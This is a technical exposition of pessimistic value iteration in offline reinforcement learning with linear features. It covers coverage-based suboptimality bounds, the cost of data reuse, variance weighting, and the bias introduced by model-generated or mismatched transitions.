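The bound is simplest in a tabular problem with deterministic transitions, where π\* follows a single path. If the data contain N_h visits to the path's state-action pair at step h, the bound is 2β Σ_h 1/√(N_h+λ). For a given β, visits to pairs off the path don't affect it. Jin, Yang and Wang call this an oracle property, because PEVI benefits from the data on π\*'s path without needing that path as an input.

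For general features, let Σ\*_h = E_π\*[φφᵀ] be the optimal policy's feature covariance at step h. The square root is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

E_π\*‖φ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} ≤ (E_π\*[φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ])^{1/2} = √tr(Λ_h⁻¹Σ\*_h).

Now suppose that, for some constant c > 0, the matrix Λ_h − (I + cKΣ\*_h) has no negative eigenvalues. The data then contain at least a fraction c of the information that K trajectories from π\* would supply in every feature direction. If σ_1, …, σ_d are the eigenvalues of Σ\*_h, all between 0 and 1, then

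tr(Λ_h⁻¹Σ\*_h) ≤ Σ_j σ_j/(1 + cKσ_j) ≤ d/(1 + cK).

The suboptimality is therefore at most 2βH√(d/(cK)), which is of order βH√(d/K) when c is constant. If π\* uses only r feature directions at each step, r replaces d in the bound.

This condition is much weaker than requiring whole trajectories that match the optimal policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives the example of a process with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing actions at random. Importance sampling evaluates a policy that always takes the same action by reweighting entire trajectories, but with 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million matches the policy throughout. At any single step, however, half the data match, so c is about ½.

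The data need not contain the pairs that π\* visits, as the earlier mixture example showed. Suppose half the data have features (1,0), half have (0,1), and π\* always visits a pair with features (½,½). The data covariance is ½I, and Σ\*_h has eigenvalues ½ and 0, so the condition holds with c = 1, apart from a negligible difference if λ < 1. A condition based on how often each pair appears would fail because the pair that π\* visits never appears in the data.

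Jin, Yang and Wang also treat the case of independent trajectories from a behaviour policy whose feature covariance has smallest eigenvalue at least c/d for some constant c. No larger order is possible, because the d eigenvalues sum to at most 1. Every elliptical norm is then of order √(d/K), and the bound has the same rate as before. Ignoring logarithms, their printed proof requires K to be of order d², rather than d as they state, but a matrix Chernoff inequality reduces the requirement to order d.

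The rate omits large constants. With d = H = 10, c = 1 and 10,000 trajectories, the bound is nearly 50, although no policy can lose more than 10. Reducing it to 1 would take about 36 million trajectories, even with the smaller β for value functions fixed in advance. A large β also affects the policy. At β = 75, the penalty exceeds 10 at any state-action pair with fewer than about 56 effective samples, so PEVI typically assigns such pairs a value of zero. If every action in a state is valued at zero, PEVI's choice among them is arbitrary.

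Steier advises practitioners to estimate coverage before deploying a policy learned offline, and not to deploy it if coverage is poor. The calculation above suggests that the theoretical bound would be too strict a test, since almost every dataset of ordinary size would fail it.

### Why online learners add Γ instead

A learner that gathers its own data is usually optimistic, meaning that it adds Γ_h to its estimates. This reverses the inequalities for ι_h, giving −2Γ_h ≤ ι_h ≤ 0. Intrinsic uncertainty is now at most zero, and spurious correlation is at most 2 Σ_h E_π̂[Γ_h]. The bound on the learner's loss therefore depends on uncertainty along the trajectories of its own policy, not those of the optimal policy.

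This is useful online because the learner then follows that path. If the uncertainty there is large, the episode may go badly, but it adds data where little existed. By the elliptical potential lemma, the average loss over K episodes is of order βH√(d/K), up to logarithmic factors. PEVI achieves the same rate when its data cover the optimal policy well. The online learner needs no coverage assumption because, as Steier notes, it creates its own coverage by exploring instead of inheriting it as an offline learner does.

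With a fixed dataset, optimism would be harmful. In the bandit example, adding the penalties instead of subtracting them would make the learner choose one of the twenty bad actions almost every time.

### A lower bound

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on how well the data cover π\*. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that for every offline algorithm there are a linear MDP, an initial state and a compliant dataset for which

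E[ suboptimality / Σ_h E_π\*‖φ(s_h,a_h)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} ] ≥ c',

where c' is a positive constant that does not depend on d, H or K.

The proof uses a process with three states in which only the first action matters. From the initial state, action b_j leads to a good state with probability p_j and otherwise to a bad state. The process then stays in whichever state it reached. The reward at every remaining step is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, so the expected total reward from choosing b_j is (H−1)p_j. With A actions and one-hot features, this is a linear MDP of dimension A+2.

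Two versions of the process differ only in whether b_1 or b_2 has the higher success probability. All other actions have the lower one. To do well in both versions, a learner must tell them apart from the data, which it can't do reliably with n trials of each action if the two success probabilities differ by about 1/√n. A wrong choice then lowers the value by about H/√n. The sum of elliptical norms along the optimal path is also of order H/√n, so the ratio of the loss to this sum does not shrink as n grows.

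For example, let H = 10 and A = 8, with 200 trials each of b_1 and b_2 and none of the other actions. If the two success probabilities are 0.5125 and 0.4875, any learner picks an inferior action at least 30% of the time in one of the two versions, where its expected loss is at least about 0.07. For the same data, at 90% confidence and again with the smaller β, PEVI's guarantee bounds the loss by 93. The upper and lower bounds match only up to β and constants, which together amount to a factor of more than 1,000 in this case.

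### What "minimax optimal" means here

Jin, Yang and Wang describe PEVI as minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension and horizon. The theorem supports this in the sense that no algorithm can have a guarantee that is always much smaller than the sum of elliptical norms along the optimal path. A worst-case lower bound does not rule out a better policy on a particular problem, so the claim in their abstract that "no other policies can do better" given the dataset is too strong.

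The lower bound also does not show that pessimism is necessary. In the example above, b_1 and b_2 have the same number of trials, so PEVI subtracts the same penalty from both and ranks them as a greedy learner would. The case for pessimism comes from problems with uneven data, such as the bandit with one well-tried action.

Not all the factors of dimension in β are necessary. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about d when the action set is small. For each candidate policy, its method keeps all the value functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on the data. It scores the policy by the lowest value these functions give the initial state, then returns the policy with the highest score. The method needs only Bellman completeness and realizability (the value function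 must be linear in the features), not linear transitions.

PEVI is more conservative because it takes the worst case separately at each state-action pair, and there may be no single value function that is that low everywhere. Suppose a policy visits pairs with features (1,0) and (0,1) equally often, and Λ is n times the identity. PEVI subtracts β/√n at both pairs. But lowering both coefficients by that much gives a vector outside the confidence ellipsoid, and no vector inside the ellipsoid lowers the policy's average value by more than β/√(2n).

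The improved bound does not come with an efficient algorithm, because searching over all policies is intractable in general. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version, but in the linear case its error falls only as the inverse cube root of the number of samples, compared with the inverse square root for PEVI.

### Choosing which rewards to label

The guarantee also implies that more data would help most along the optimal policy's path. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses this idea for datasets that record transitions but no rewards, where a person or an expensive test can supply only a few of the missing rewards.

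The method fits the rewards by ridge regression on the labelled transitions and subtracts a multiple α of the elliptical norm, which now uses a covariance matrix built from those transitions alone. The resulting estimate is never too high, and is too low by at most twice the penalty, just as in PEVI. The learner's loss is then at most the sum of a term for the transition data, which labelling cannot change, and

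(2α/(1−γ)) (E_π\*[‖φ‖²_{Λ_Y⁻¹}])^{1/2},

where Λ_Y is the matrix for the labelled transitions and γ is a discount factor that replaces the fixed horizon. The ideal labels are those that most reduce this quantity. Since π\* is unknown, the method favours transitions that are uncertain and that, under the current policy, tend to lead to states with high estimated value.

In a constructed linear MDP with 48 states, the method needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return available with all 4,096 rewards, while random labelling needed 132. It also did well on four control tasks with learned features, where the linear assumptions may not hold. To reach 95% in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, it needed labels for 0.71% of the states, compared with 7.06% for random labelling.

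The experiments support the labelling rule better than they support the full bound. The bound's transition term uses the largest elliptical norm among pairs in the dataset instead of an average over the path of π\*. This works only if the data cover that path. Otherwise, the largest norm in the dataset can approach zero as K grows even if the policy's loss does not.

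## What does it cost to reuse the same data, and how can the bound be tightened?

For a value function fixed in advance, the self-normalised inequality gives a confidence multiplier β of order √d·H (orders here and below ignore logarithmic factors). But PEVI computes V̂_{h+1} from the same trajectories that supply the regression targets at step h. To allow for this reuse, Jin, Yang and Wang need β of order dH, which multiplies the number of trajectories required for a given accuracy by d.

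### How reuse biases the noise

When the targets use V̂_{h+1}, the noise can have a nonzero mean. For example, in a two-step episode, the first step always has the same state and action, and leads to state x or state y with probability ½ each. The second step always gives a reward of 1. With λ = 1, the ridge estimate of a state's value after N visits is N/(N+1). If there are two trajectories, they reach the same state with probability ½. That state's estimated value is then 2/3 and the other's is 0, so the expectation of V̂ under the true transition probabilities is 1/3, and both transitions have noise of +1/3. If the trajectories reach different states, both estimates are ½ and the noise is zero. The mean noise is therefore 1/6.

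The bias arises because a state that happens to appear more often gets a higher estimate, and that estimate then enters more of the targets. It shrinks quickly here, to about 0.018 with ten trajectories. In large datasets, a pessimistic penalty adds to the bias because the penalty is smaller at states that appear more often. A proof must also cover less favourable cases, such as value functions that take a maximum over many noisy estimates.

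### Covering every possible value function

Jin, Yang and Wang handle the dependence by bounding the noise for every function that PEVI could produce. Each such function has the form

V(s) = max_a clip( φ(s,a)ᵀw − β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹} ),

where clip truncates to the allowed range. Its parameters are the vector w, the number β and the matrix Λ. There are infinitely many of these functions, but a finite set can approximate them all. An ε-cover is a set of functions such that every possible V is within ε of some member at every state.

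To count the members, let A = β²Λ⁻¹. Taking a maximum or truncating never increases the largest difference between two functions, and |√x − √y| ≤ √|x−y|. Changing (w, A) to (w', A') therefore changes V by at most

‖w − w'‖ + √‖A − A'‖_F.

It is enough to approximate w to within ε/2 and A to within ε²/4. The ridge solution satisfies ‖ŵ‖ ≤ H√(Kd/λ), and ‖A‖_F ≤ √d·B²/λ if β is at most B. A ball of radius r in n dimensions has a cover of precision δ with at most (1+2r/δ)ⁿ points. Since w has d entries and A has d², some ε-cover N_ε satisfies

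log|N_ε| ≤ d log(1 + 4H√(Kd/λ)/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d·B²/(λε²)).

The d² term comes entirely from the elliptical penalty. Without it, V would depend only on w, the log covering number would be of order d, and β would remain of order √d·H even with reused data.

The next step is to apply the self-normalised inequality to each member of the cover, with failure probability ξ/(H|N_ε|). All the bounds then hold together, at every step, with probability at least 1−ξ. Replacing V̂ by the nearest member changes each noise value by at most 2ε, which changes ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹} by at most 2ε√K. Hence

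‖S(V̂)‖_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ (H/2)√( log(det Λ/λ^d) + 2 log(H|N_ε|/ξ) ) + 2ε√K.

With ε = H/√K, the last term is 2H and the square root is of order d, so β is of order dH.

β appears on both sides of the inequality because it also determines the size of the cover. But it enters the right-hand side only through a logarithm, so the inequality holds if the constant in β is large enough. Jin, Yang and Wang set β = c·dH√log(2dHK/ξ), and their proof requires c to be about 22. With d = H = 10, 10,000 trajectories and 90% confidence, β is about 8,900, and the penalty exceeds 10, the largest possible value, at every state-action pair. The inequality above is tighter and allows a β of about 380, which is still five times the 75 for a value function fixed in advance.

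When the data cover the optimal policy well, the elliptical norms along its path are of order √(d/K). The bound on PEVI's loss is then of order

dH × H × √(d/K) = d^{3/2}H²/√K,

compared with dH²/√K if the smaller β were valid.

### Using different trajectories at each step

The most direct remedy is to use separate data for each step. Jin, Yang and Wang divide the trajectories into H equal groups and use one group for each regression. V̂_{h+1} then depends only on the groups for steps h+1 to H, so it acts as a fixed function at step h, and β of order √d·H is enough.

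Alternating between two groups would not work. V̂_{h+1} depends on V̂_{h+2}, which would come from the same group as the targets at step h.

If the experimenter adapted data collection to earlier results, the order of the groups matters too. Jin, Yang and Wang use the earliest trajectories for step H and the latest for step 1. The data used to compute V̂_{h+1} then predate the data for step h, so they cannot depend on the outcomes at step h. Their pseudocode instead assigns trajectories to groups at random, which is safe for independent trajectories but not for adaptively collected ones.

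The cost is that each regression has only K/H trajectories, which raises the elliptical norms by a factor of √H. With good coverage, the bound on the loss becomes

√d·H × H × √(dH/K) = dH^{5/2}/√K.

The bound with data splitting is smaller than PEVI's original bound when H is smaller than d. Splitting reduces the bound by a factor of about 3.2 when d = 100 and H = 10, and increases it by the same factor when d = 10 and H = 100. Jin, Yang and Wang also suggest that splitting generally helps if the covering number exceeds e^H, but splitting can increase the bound even when this condition holds. With d = 10 and H = 50, the log covering number is at least of order 100, yet splitting increases the bound by a factor of about 2.2.

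Splitting is more attractive for kernel regression, which can use infinitely many features. A cover of the possible value functions may then be extremely large, but the fixed-function bound depends only on the largest possible log-determinant for K/H observations. For a kernel whose eigenvalues decay exponentially, β is H times a power of log K.

### Separating the optimal value function

Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use all the trajectories at every step and split the value function instead. Let V\* be the optimal value function at the next step. Then

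(P̂ − P)V̂ = (P̂ − P)V\* + (P̂ − P)(V̂ − V\*).

Because V\* does not depend on the data, the fixed-function inequality bounds the first term, (P̂ − P)V\*, with a multiplier of order √d·H. The remainder, (P̂ − P)(V̂ − V\*), still requires a covering argument, but its multiplier is d times the range of V̂ − V\*, which is small if V̂ is accurate.

Xiong and colleagues show that V̂ is accurate by assuming that the trajectories are independent and come from one behaviour policy. They also assume that κ, the smallest eigenvalue, over all steps, of that policy's feature covariance E[φφᵀ], is positive. Every elliptical norm is then at most of order 1/√(Kκ) once K is large enough.

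The proof works backward from the last step. Suppose β of order √d·H is valid at all later steps. Each of those steps adds an error of at most order √d·H/√(Kκ), so V̂ differs from V\* by at most order √d·H²/√(Kκ). The multiplier for the remainder is therefore

d × √d·H²/√(Kκ) = d^{3/2}H²/√(Kκ),

which is below √d·H once K exceeds d²H²/κ. The smaller β is then valid at the current step as well, and the argument can continue to the step before.

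The resulting algorithm, LinPEVI-ADV, is PEVI with a smaller β. V\* appears only in the proof, so the learner does not need to know it. With good coverage, the bound on the loss is of order dH²/√K.

The drawback is that LinPEVI-ADV assumes κ > 0, which requires data in every feature direction, whereas PEVI needs data only in the directions that the optimal policy uses. If a direction is missing, κ is zero and the theorem does not apply. If a direction is rare, the theorem requires a larger dataset, but its bound then depends on coverage along the optimal policy's path, as PEVI's does. Since κ is at most 1/d, the required number of trajectories K is at least of order d³H², or 100,000 for d = H = 10, before constants and logarithms.

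The split also makes it possible to remove √d from the multiplier when there are few distinct feature vectors. If there are M of them, Xiong and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to V\* at each one, which gives a multiplier of order H√log(HM/ξ) under the same condition on K. In a tabular problem M = d, so the multiplier grows with √log d instead of √d. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the noise in V\*, unlike the noise in V̂, still has mean zero after conditioning on all the states and actions at step h.

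Two other methods avoid the extra √d without relying on V\*. An actor-critic method by Zanette and colleagues perturbs the coefficient vectors directly, so its action values remain linear in φ. The Bellman-consistent method described earlier applies pessimism only to the value of the initial state. But both methods' bounds depend on the number of actions, and Xiong and colleagues knew of no way to improve either bound's dependence on H by weighting the data.

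### Weighting each transition by its variance

The multipliers of order √d·H contain H because they depend on the range of the targets, not their variance. Yin, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation*, therefore give less weight to transitions with noisier outcomes. Their method, variance-aware pessimistic value iteration (VAPVI), minimises

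Σ_τ (y^τ − φ^τᵀw)²/σ_τ² + λ‖w‖²,

where σ_τ² is an estimate of the variance of the next-step value, with a minimum of 1. The matching covariance matrix is

Λ_σ = Σ_τ φ^τφ^τᵀ/σ_τ² + λI.

If the variance estimates are accurate, dividing the noise by σ_τ leaves a variance of at most about 1. A variance-based (Bernstein-type) inequality then gives a multiplier of order √d, and the scale of the values now enters through Λ_σ. Because σ_τ² is at most H², the new penalty √d‖φ‖_{Λ_σ⁻¹} is at most of order √d·H‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

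In a tabular problem, all transitions from the same state-action pair have the same variance, so the weights cancel from the estimate except for the effect of λ. Weighting helps by reducing the penalty from √d·H/√N to √d·σ/√N, where N is the number of visits to the pair.

With general features, weighting can also improve the estimate. Suppose H = 10 and the next-step value is always 0 under one base law and always 8 under another. At a pair that mixes the two laws equally, the value is 0 or 8 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 4. The data contain 100 transitions from pairs that follow only the first law, 100 from pairs that follow only the second, and 100 from the equal mixture. Ordinary regression estimates the expected value at the mixed pair with a standard deviation of 0.13. Weighted regression reduces this to 0.012 by relying mostly on the noiseless transitions from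 the unmixed pairs. The penalty at the mixed pair falls by a factor of about eight.

Weighting improves the dependence on H because the expected variances along a trajectory have a bounded sum. With deterministic rewards, the expected variances of the next-step values under the optimal policy add up to the variance of its total reward, which is at most H². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the corresponding standard deviations add up to at most √(H × H²) = H^{3/2}. A bound based on range would use H at each of the H steps, for a total of H². If the weighted data cover the optimal policy well, the loss is at most of order dH^{3/2}/√K.

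The learner must estimate the variances. Two ridge regressions are enough, because Var(V) = PV² − (PV)² and both PV² and PV are linear in φ. But the weights then depend on the data as well, which complicates the analysis. Yin and colleagues use V̂_{h+1} in both the weights and the targets, and Xiong and colleagues found that the proof doesn't account for the dependence of V̂_{h+1} on the transitions at step h. The proof would be valid if the data at different steps were independent, as when a simulator is queried separately for each step, but data from complete episodes are not independent across steps.

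Xiong and colleagues close the gap with LinPEVI-ADV+, which runs LinPEVI-ADV on a separate dataset to estimate the variances. This only doubles the total amount of data. The proof then splits V̂ around V\* as before. The main term now involves a fixed function and weights independent of the main dataset, so the Bernstein-type inequality applies. However, the variance estimates are accurate enough only when K exceeds a threshold of order d²H⁶/κ. For d = H = 10, this is at least a billion trajectories.

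Above that threshold there is little left to gain in the worst case. Xiong and colleagues prove that, when K is at least of order d⁴, every offline algorithm has a loss of at least a constant times

√d Σ_h E_π\*‖φ(s_h,a_h)‖_{Λ\*_h⁻¹}

on some linear MDP, where Λ\*_h is the weighted covariance with the true variances of V\*, again with a minimum of 1. This matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

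The following table compares the methods. The rates assume good coverage of the optimal policy.

| Method | Multiplier | Conditions on the data | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEVI with a covering argument | dH | Compliance | d^{3/2}H²/√K |
| PEVI with sample splitting | √d·H | Separate trajectories for each step | dH^{5/2}/√K |
| LinPEVI-ADV | √d·H | Independent trajectories, κ > 0, K above d²H²/κ | dH²/√K |
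| VAPVI | √d, with weighted norm | Independent steps, κ > 0, large K | dH^{3/2}/√K |
| LinPEVI-ADV+ | √d, with weighted norm | Independent trajectories, κ > 0, K above d²H⁶/κ | dH^{3/2}/√K |

With d = H = 10, sample splitting gives the same rate as the covering argument. LinPEVI-ADV improves on that rate by a factor of about 3, and LinPEVI-ADV+ by a factor of 10. But both need such large datasets that, with 10,000 trajectories, only the covering argument and sample splitting provide a guarantee.

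### The online counterpart

Online learners also reuse data, because each new value estimate depends on all the earlier transitions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) combines variance weights with the split around V\* in the LSVI-UCB++ algorithm. Its regret, the total loss over K episodes, is of order d√(H³K) when K is large, compared with √(d³H⁴K) for the earlier algorithm of Jin and colleagues. The new rate matches a known lower bound, and the average loss per episode, dH^{3/2}/√K, is the same as the rate for LinPEVI-ADV+.

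LSVI-UCB++ does not need to assume that κ > 0. It maintains an optimistic and a pessimistic value estimate that lie above and below V\*, respectively, with high probability. The difference between them bounds the error in V̂ and in the variance estimates, and shrinks as the algorithm explores.

Online learning creates another difficulty, because the algorithm sets each transition's weight once but keeps changing the value estimates. He et al. take the minimum of each new optimistic estimate and the previous one, so that the estimate never increases. But a minimum over many functions is more complex than any one of them, and updating it every episode would multiply the log covering number by K. The algorithm therefore updates its estimates only when the determinant of a covariance matrix has doubled, which happens at most dH times, up to a logarithmic factor. An offline learner works through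 the steps once, so it needs neither the minimum nor the delayed updates.

The d√(H³K) rate describes the regret bound only for very long runs. The full bound also has a term of order d⁷H⁸, which is larger until K reaches about d¹²H¹³, or 10²⁵ episodes when d = H = 10.

### Are elliptical bonuses wider than necessary?

The finite-feature result suggests that an elliptical bound may be wider than necessary. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) show in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the width affects how some online algorithms perform. They show that the expected regret of LSVI-UCB++ is at most of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵ when every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least Δ.

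They also prove a lower bound of order d²H³/Δ on the expected regret of a class of algorithms called persistent ellipsoidal optimism. These algorithms add β‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} to a ridge estimate at every update, and with high probability their error bounds are valid at every state-action pair, including pairs that no policy can reach. For each such algorithm, the lower bound holds on some linear MDP once the number of episodes is large enough. The class includes LSVI-UCB++, so its upper bound has the right leading term.

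The hard example has about d unknown transition directions at each of about H steps, and testing a direction means taking an action that is worse by at least Δ. Let D_i be the amount of data in direction i and η_i the error of the estimate there. The error bound must hold for combinations of directions as well as for each direction alone, which implies that

Σ_i D_iη_i² ≤ 2β².

The algorithm keeps testing direction i until its bonus, β/√D_i, falls to about Δ. Once the bonus is this small in most directions, the inequality implies that the typical error is at most about Δ/√d. Estimates that accurate require about dH²/Δ² trials in each direction, and each trial adds at least Δ to the regret. Over d directions and H steps, the total regret is of order d²H³/Δ.

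H²/Δ² trials per direction would be enough for accuracy Δ, and the total would be only dH³/Δ. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, dH³ log K/Δ, for every learning algorithm. Elliptical bonuses may therefore increase the total by a factor of d, up to logarithms, but it remains open whether any other algorithm can achieve the smaller rate.

The lower bound does not apply directly to offline learning, because it measures the losses from actions that an optimistic learner takes while gathering data, and an offline learner gathers no data.

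Excess width still harms offline learning, because it makes a pessimistic learner reject good actions. Suppose one action is better by Δ than a well-tried alternative. With β of order √d·H, PEVI chooses the better action only after about dH²/Δ² effective samples. A bound for that action alone would need about H²/Δ², up to logarithms. The lower bound of Xiong and colleagues shows that no offline method can avoid the factor √d in every linear MDP, but their finite-feature bound doesn't have this factor when the number of distinct feature vectors is modest.

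## What happens when the learned model or the linear assumption is wrong?

The bounds so far assume that each regression target is correct on average. This assumption fails if some transitions come from an inaccurate model instead of the environment, or if the true backup is not linear in the features. In both cases the targets contain bias as well as noise, and more data of the same kind does not average the bias away.

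Suppose the target at a pair with features φ_i is φ_iᵀw + ε_i + b_i, where ε_i is mean-zero noise and b_i is a systematic error. The derivation of the one-step identity then gives one extra term:

φᵀŵ − φᵀw = Σ_i c_iε_i − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w + Σ_i c_ib_i.

The squared weights add up to at most ‖φ‖²_{Λ⁻¹}, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Σ_i c_ib_i| ≤ ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} (Σ_i b_i²)^{1/2}.

In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) use this algebra for backups that are only approximately linear. The algebra applies equally well to transitions generated by a model.

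### Adding transitions from a model

*FaST* (2026) describes synthetic data augmentation, a common practice. The learner fits a generative model to the dataset, draws new transitions from the model, and trains on these alone or together with the real data.

Let P̃ be a separately trained model, and suppose M transitions from it join the K real ones. Generated transition j starts at a pair (s_j,a_j) with features φ_j, and its next state comes from P̃(·|s_j,a_j). Assume the generated rewards are correct on average, so that only the next states can be wrong. The enlarged covariance is

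Λ̃ = Λ + Σ_j φ_jφ_jᵀ.

The correct mean for a generated target is (BV̂)(s_j,a_j), but its actual mean uses P̃ in place of P. Its bias is therefore

b_j = ((P̃ − P)V̂)(s_j,a_j).

The real transitions have no such bias, so the generated ones add the following error to the estimate at φ:

φᵀΛ̃⁻¹ Σ_j φ_jb_j, which is at most ‖φ‖_{Λ̃⁻¹} √M max_j|b_j| in size.

If many generated transitions have features in the direction of φ, ‖φ‖_{Λ̃⁻¹} falls roughly as 1/√M. The factor √M in the bias bound cancels this decrease, so the bias bound does not shrink, although the bounds on noise and regularisation do. A learner that computes β‖φ‖_{Λ̃⁻¹} as if all K+M transitions were real can therefore make its penalty arbitrarily small by generating more data, without reducing the bias.

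For a fixed value function, the self-normalised inequality still holds if the generated transitions come after the real ones in the ordering, because each generated next state then has mean-zero noise around its expectation under P̃. The inequality bounds this noise but does not bound b_j.

### The worked example with generated transitions

The earlier example has nine real transitions at e₁, one at e₂ and λ = 1. At φ = (½,½), where the elliptical norm is 0.387, ridge regression on the true next-state values gives 0.35, but the true value is 0.55.

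Suppose we add eight generated transitions at e₂ from a model with P̃(g|e₂) = 0.9, when the true probability is 0.5. Both diagonal entries of Λ̃ are then 10, and the norm at φ falls to 0.224. Each generated transition has weight 0.5/10 = 0.05 and bias 0.4, so together they add an error of 8 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.16. The general bound on this error is 0.224 × √8 × 0.4 = 0.25.

Averaged over the generated draws, the estimate rises from 0.35 (0.20 too low) to 0.71 (0.16 too high). The noise in the real data contributes +0.055 and the ridge penalty contributes −0.055. These cancel, so the bias accounts for the entire 0.16 error.

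The generated transitions still make the estimate more accurate on average. Over fresh draws of all the next states, the root-mean-square error at φ falls from 0.21 to 0.14, because the reduction in noise and shrinkage outweighs the bias. But the penalty goes wrong, as the table shows for a pair with features e₂ and a true value of 0.5. The penalty is the 90% confidence width from the enlarged covariance, with ‖w‖ known.

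| Generated transitions | Elliptical norm | Penalty | Bias | Mean estimate | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.53 | 0 | 0 | −1.53 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

With eight generated transitions, the penalty is large enough to cover the bias. With 100, the supposedly pessimistic value is 0.64, which is above the true value. At the mixed pair, the penalty stays larger than the bias however many transitions the model generates at e₂, but only because e₁ still has nine transitions.

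### A model fitted to the same data

Suppose the learner generates its extra targets from the ridge estimate itself, using the predicted mean φ_jᵀŵ as the target at each new pair. Since Λŵ = Σ_τ φ^τy^τ, the new estimate is

Λ̃⁻¹(Λŵ + Σ_j φ_jφ_jᵀŵ) = Λ̃⁻¹Λ̃ŵ = ŵ.

The estimate does not change at any state-action pair, so its error does not change either, but the elliptical norm still shrinks. In the example, eight such targets at e₂ would lower the norm at the mixed pair from 0.387 to 0.224 and leave the error at −0.20.

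A neural network fitted to the same dataset will not reproduce ŵ exactly, and it may predict better. But any improvement must come from the assumptions built into the network about how transitions vary between states, because the transitions it generates contain no new observations of the environment. Counting them as observations in Λ̃ is justified only to the extent that those assumptions are right.

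### Bounding the bias

If the learner knows a number B that is at least max_j|b_j|, it can use the penalty

(β̃ + √M·B)‖φ‖_{Λ̃⁻¹},

where β̃ is the confidence multiplier computed from Λ̃. At a pair whose direction the generated transitions cover well, this penalty approaches B as M grows. Generated data can therefore improve the guarantee only at pairs where B is smaller than the penalty from the real data alone. The learner can also compute the weights c̃_j = φᵀΛ̃⁻¹φ_j and use B Σ_j|c̃_j| as the bound on the bias, which is never larger than B√M‖φ‖_{Λ̃⁻¹}. In the example it gives exactly 0.16.

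One way to find B is through the total-variation distance between P̃ and P, which is half of ‖P̃ − P‖₁, the sum or integral of the absolute differences in probability. If V̂ takes values between 0 and H, then

|b_j| ≤ H × (total-variation distance at (s_j,a_j)).

In the example, the distance is 0.4 and the values have range 1, so the bound is exact, but it can be very loose in other cases. A driving model that always predicts the wrong sky colour has a total-variation distance of 1 from the true transitions, even if the sky has no effect on the value of any action.

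The distance involves the unknown P, so the learner needs a bound on it too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, derive one from ridge regression on next states. They study sequences of medical treatments, where the features may depend on a patient's whole history. In their model the next state is a vector

s' = Wφ + noise,

where W is unknown, and the noise has a known distribution and length at most σ. The mean next state is linear in φ, but the transition probabilities generally are not, so this is not a linear MDP.

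Their argument has three steps. First, a vector version of the self-normalised inequality bounds the error in the predicted mean: ‖Ŵφ − Wφ‖ ≤ β_W‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}. Second, the learned and true distributions have the same shape and differ only in where they are centred. If the noise density changes by at most C_L per unit of distance, the two densities differ at any point by at most C_L‖Ŵφ − Wφ‖. Third, both densities are zero outside two balls of radius σ, so multiplying by the volume of the balls bounds the total difference. If the state has q coordinates and v_q is the volume of the unit ball in q dimensions, this gives

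‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≤ 2v_qσ^q C_L β_W ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

The paper prints σ where this formula has σ^q. When q > 1, the printed constant is too small if σ > 1 and larger than necessary if σ < 1.

The bound on ‖P̂ − P‖₁ is informative only when it is below 2, since the distance never exceeds 2, and getting it that low takes a lot of data. The noise density must fall continuously to zero at the edge of its ball and still integrate to one, so v_qσ^qC_L is at least (q+1)/σ. Together with the formula for β_W, this keeps the bound above 2 at any pair with fewer than 8q(q+1)² log 5 effective samples. This threshold is about 230 when the state has q = 2 coordinates and about 15,600 when q = 10.

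POLAR plans in the learned model and subtracts a multiple of the bound from the reward. It computes Λ from real transitions only, without pooling generated ones, so generating more transitions does not shrink the penalty. In theory the multiplier is the largest total reward that could still follow, but the simulations use several values between 0 and 100. For this class of models, the loss from estimating the transitions is of order H²/√K for K trajectories, which matches a lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

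The result depends on knowing the noise distribution. If the assumed noise has the wrong shape, P̂ differs from P even when Ŵ is exact, and the elliptical norm does not measure that difference. The bound is also largest where real data are scarce, which is where generated transitions would be most useful.

### Data from a similar environment

The same bias appears when the extra transitions are real but come from a different environment, such as another hospital or last year's customers. Zhang and Sinclair analyse this case for linear mixture MDPs, with a learner that starts from the mismatched data and then gathers its own. They assume that the distance between the two environments' mixture weights is at most a known Δ. If α_off and α are the weights of the old and new environments, then in the earlier notation the bias at a pair is x_Vᵀ(α_off − α), which is at most ‖x_V‖Δ.

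The algorithm keeps one estimate from the new data and another from the pooled data, and uses whichever is more reliable. Apart from constants and logarithms, its regret bound is never worse than the bound for learning from the new data alone, and it is better when the old dataset is large and the mismatch Δ is small. If the old data cover some directions poorly, the relevant quantity is Δ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the old data's design matrix, so the algorithm can tolerate a larger mismatch when coverage is better. Pooling the data without allowing for the mismatch can make the total loss grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

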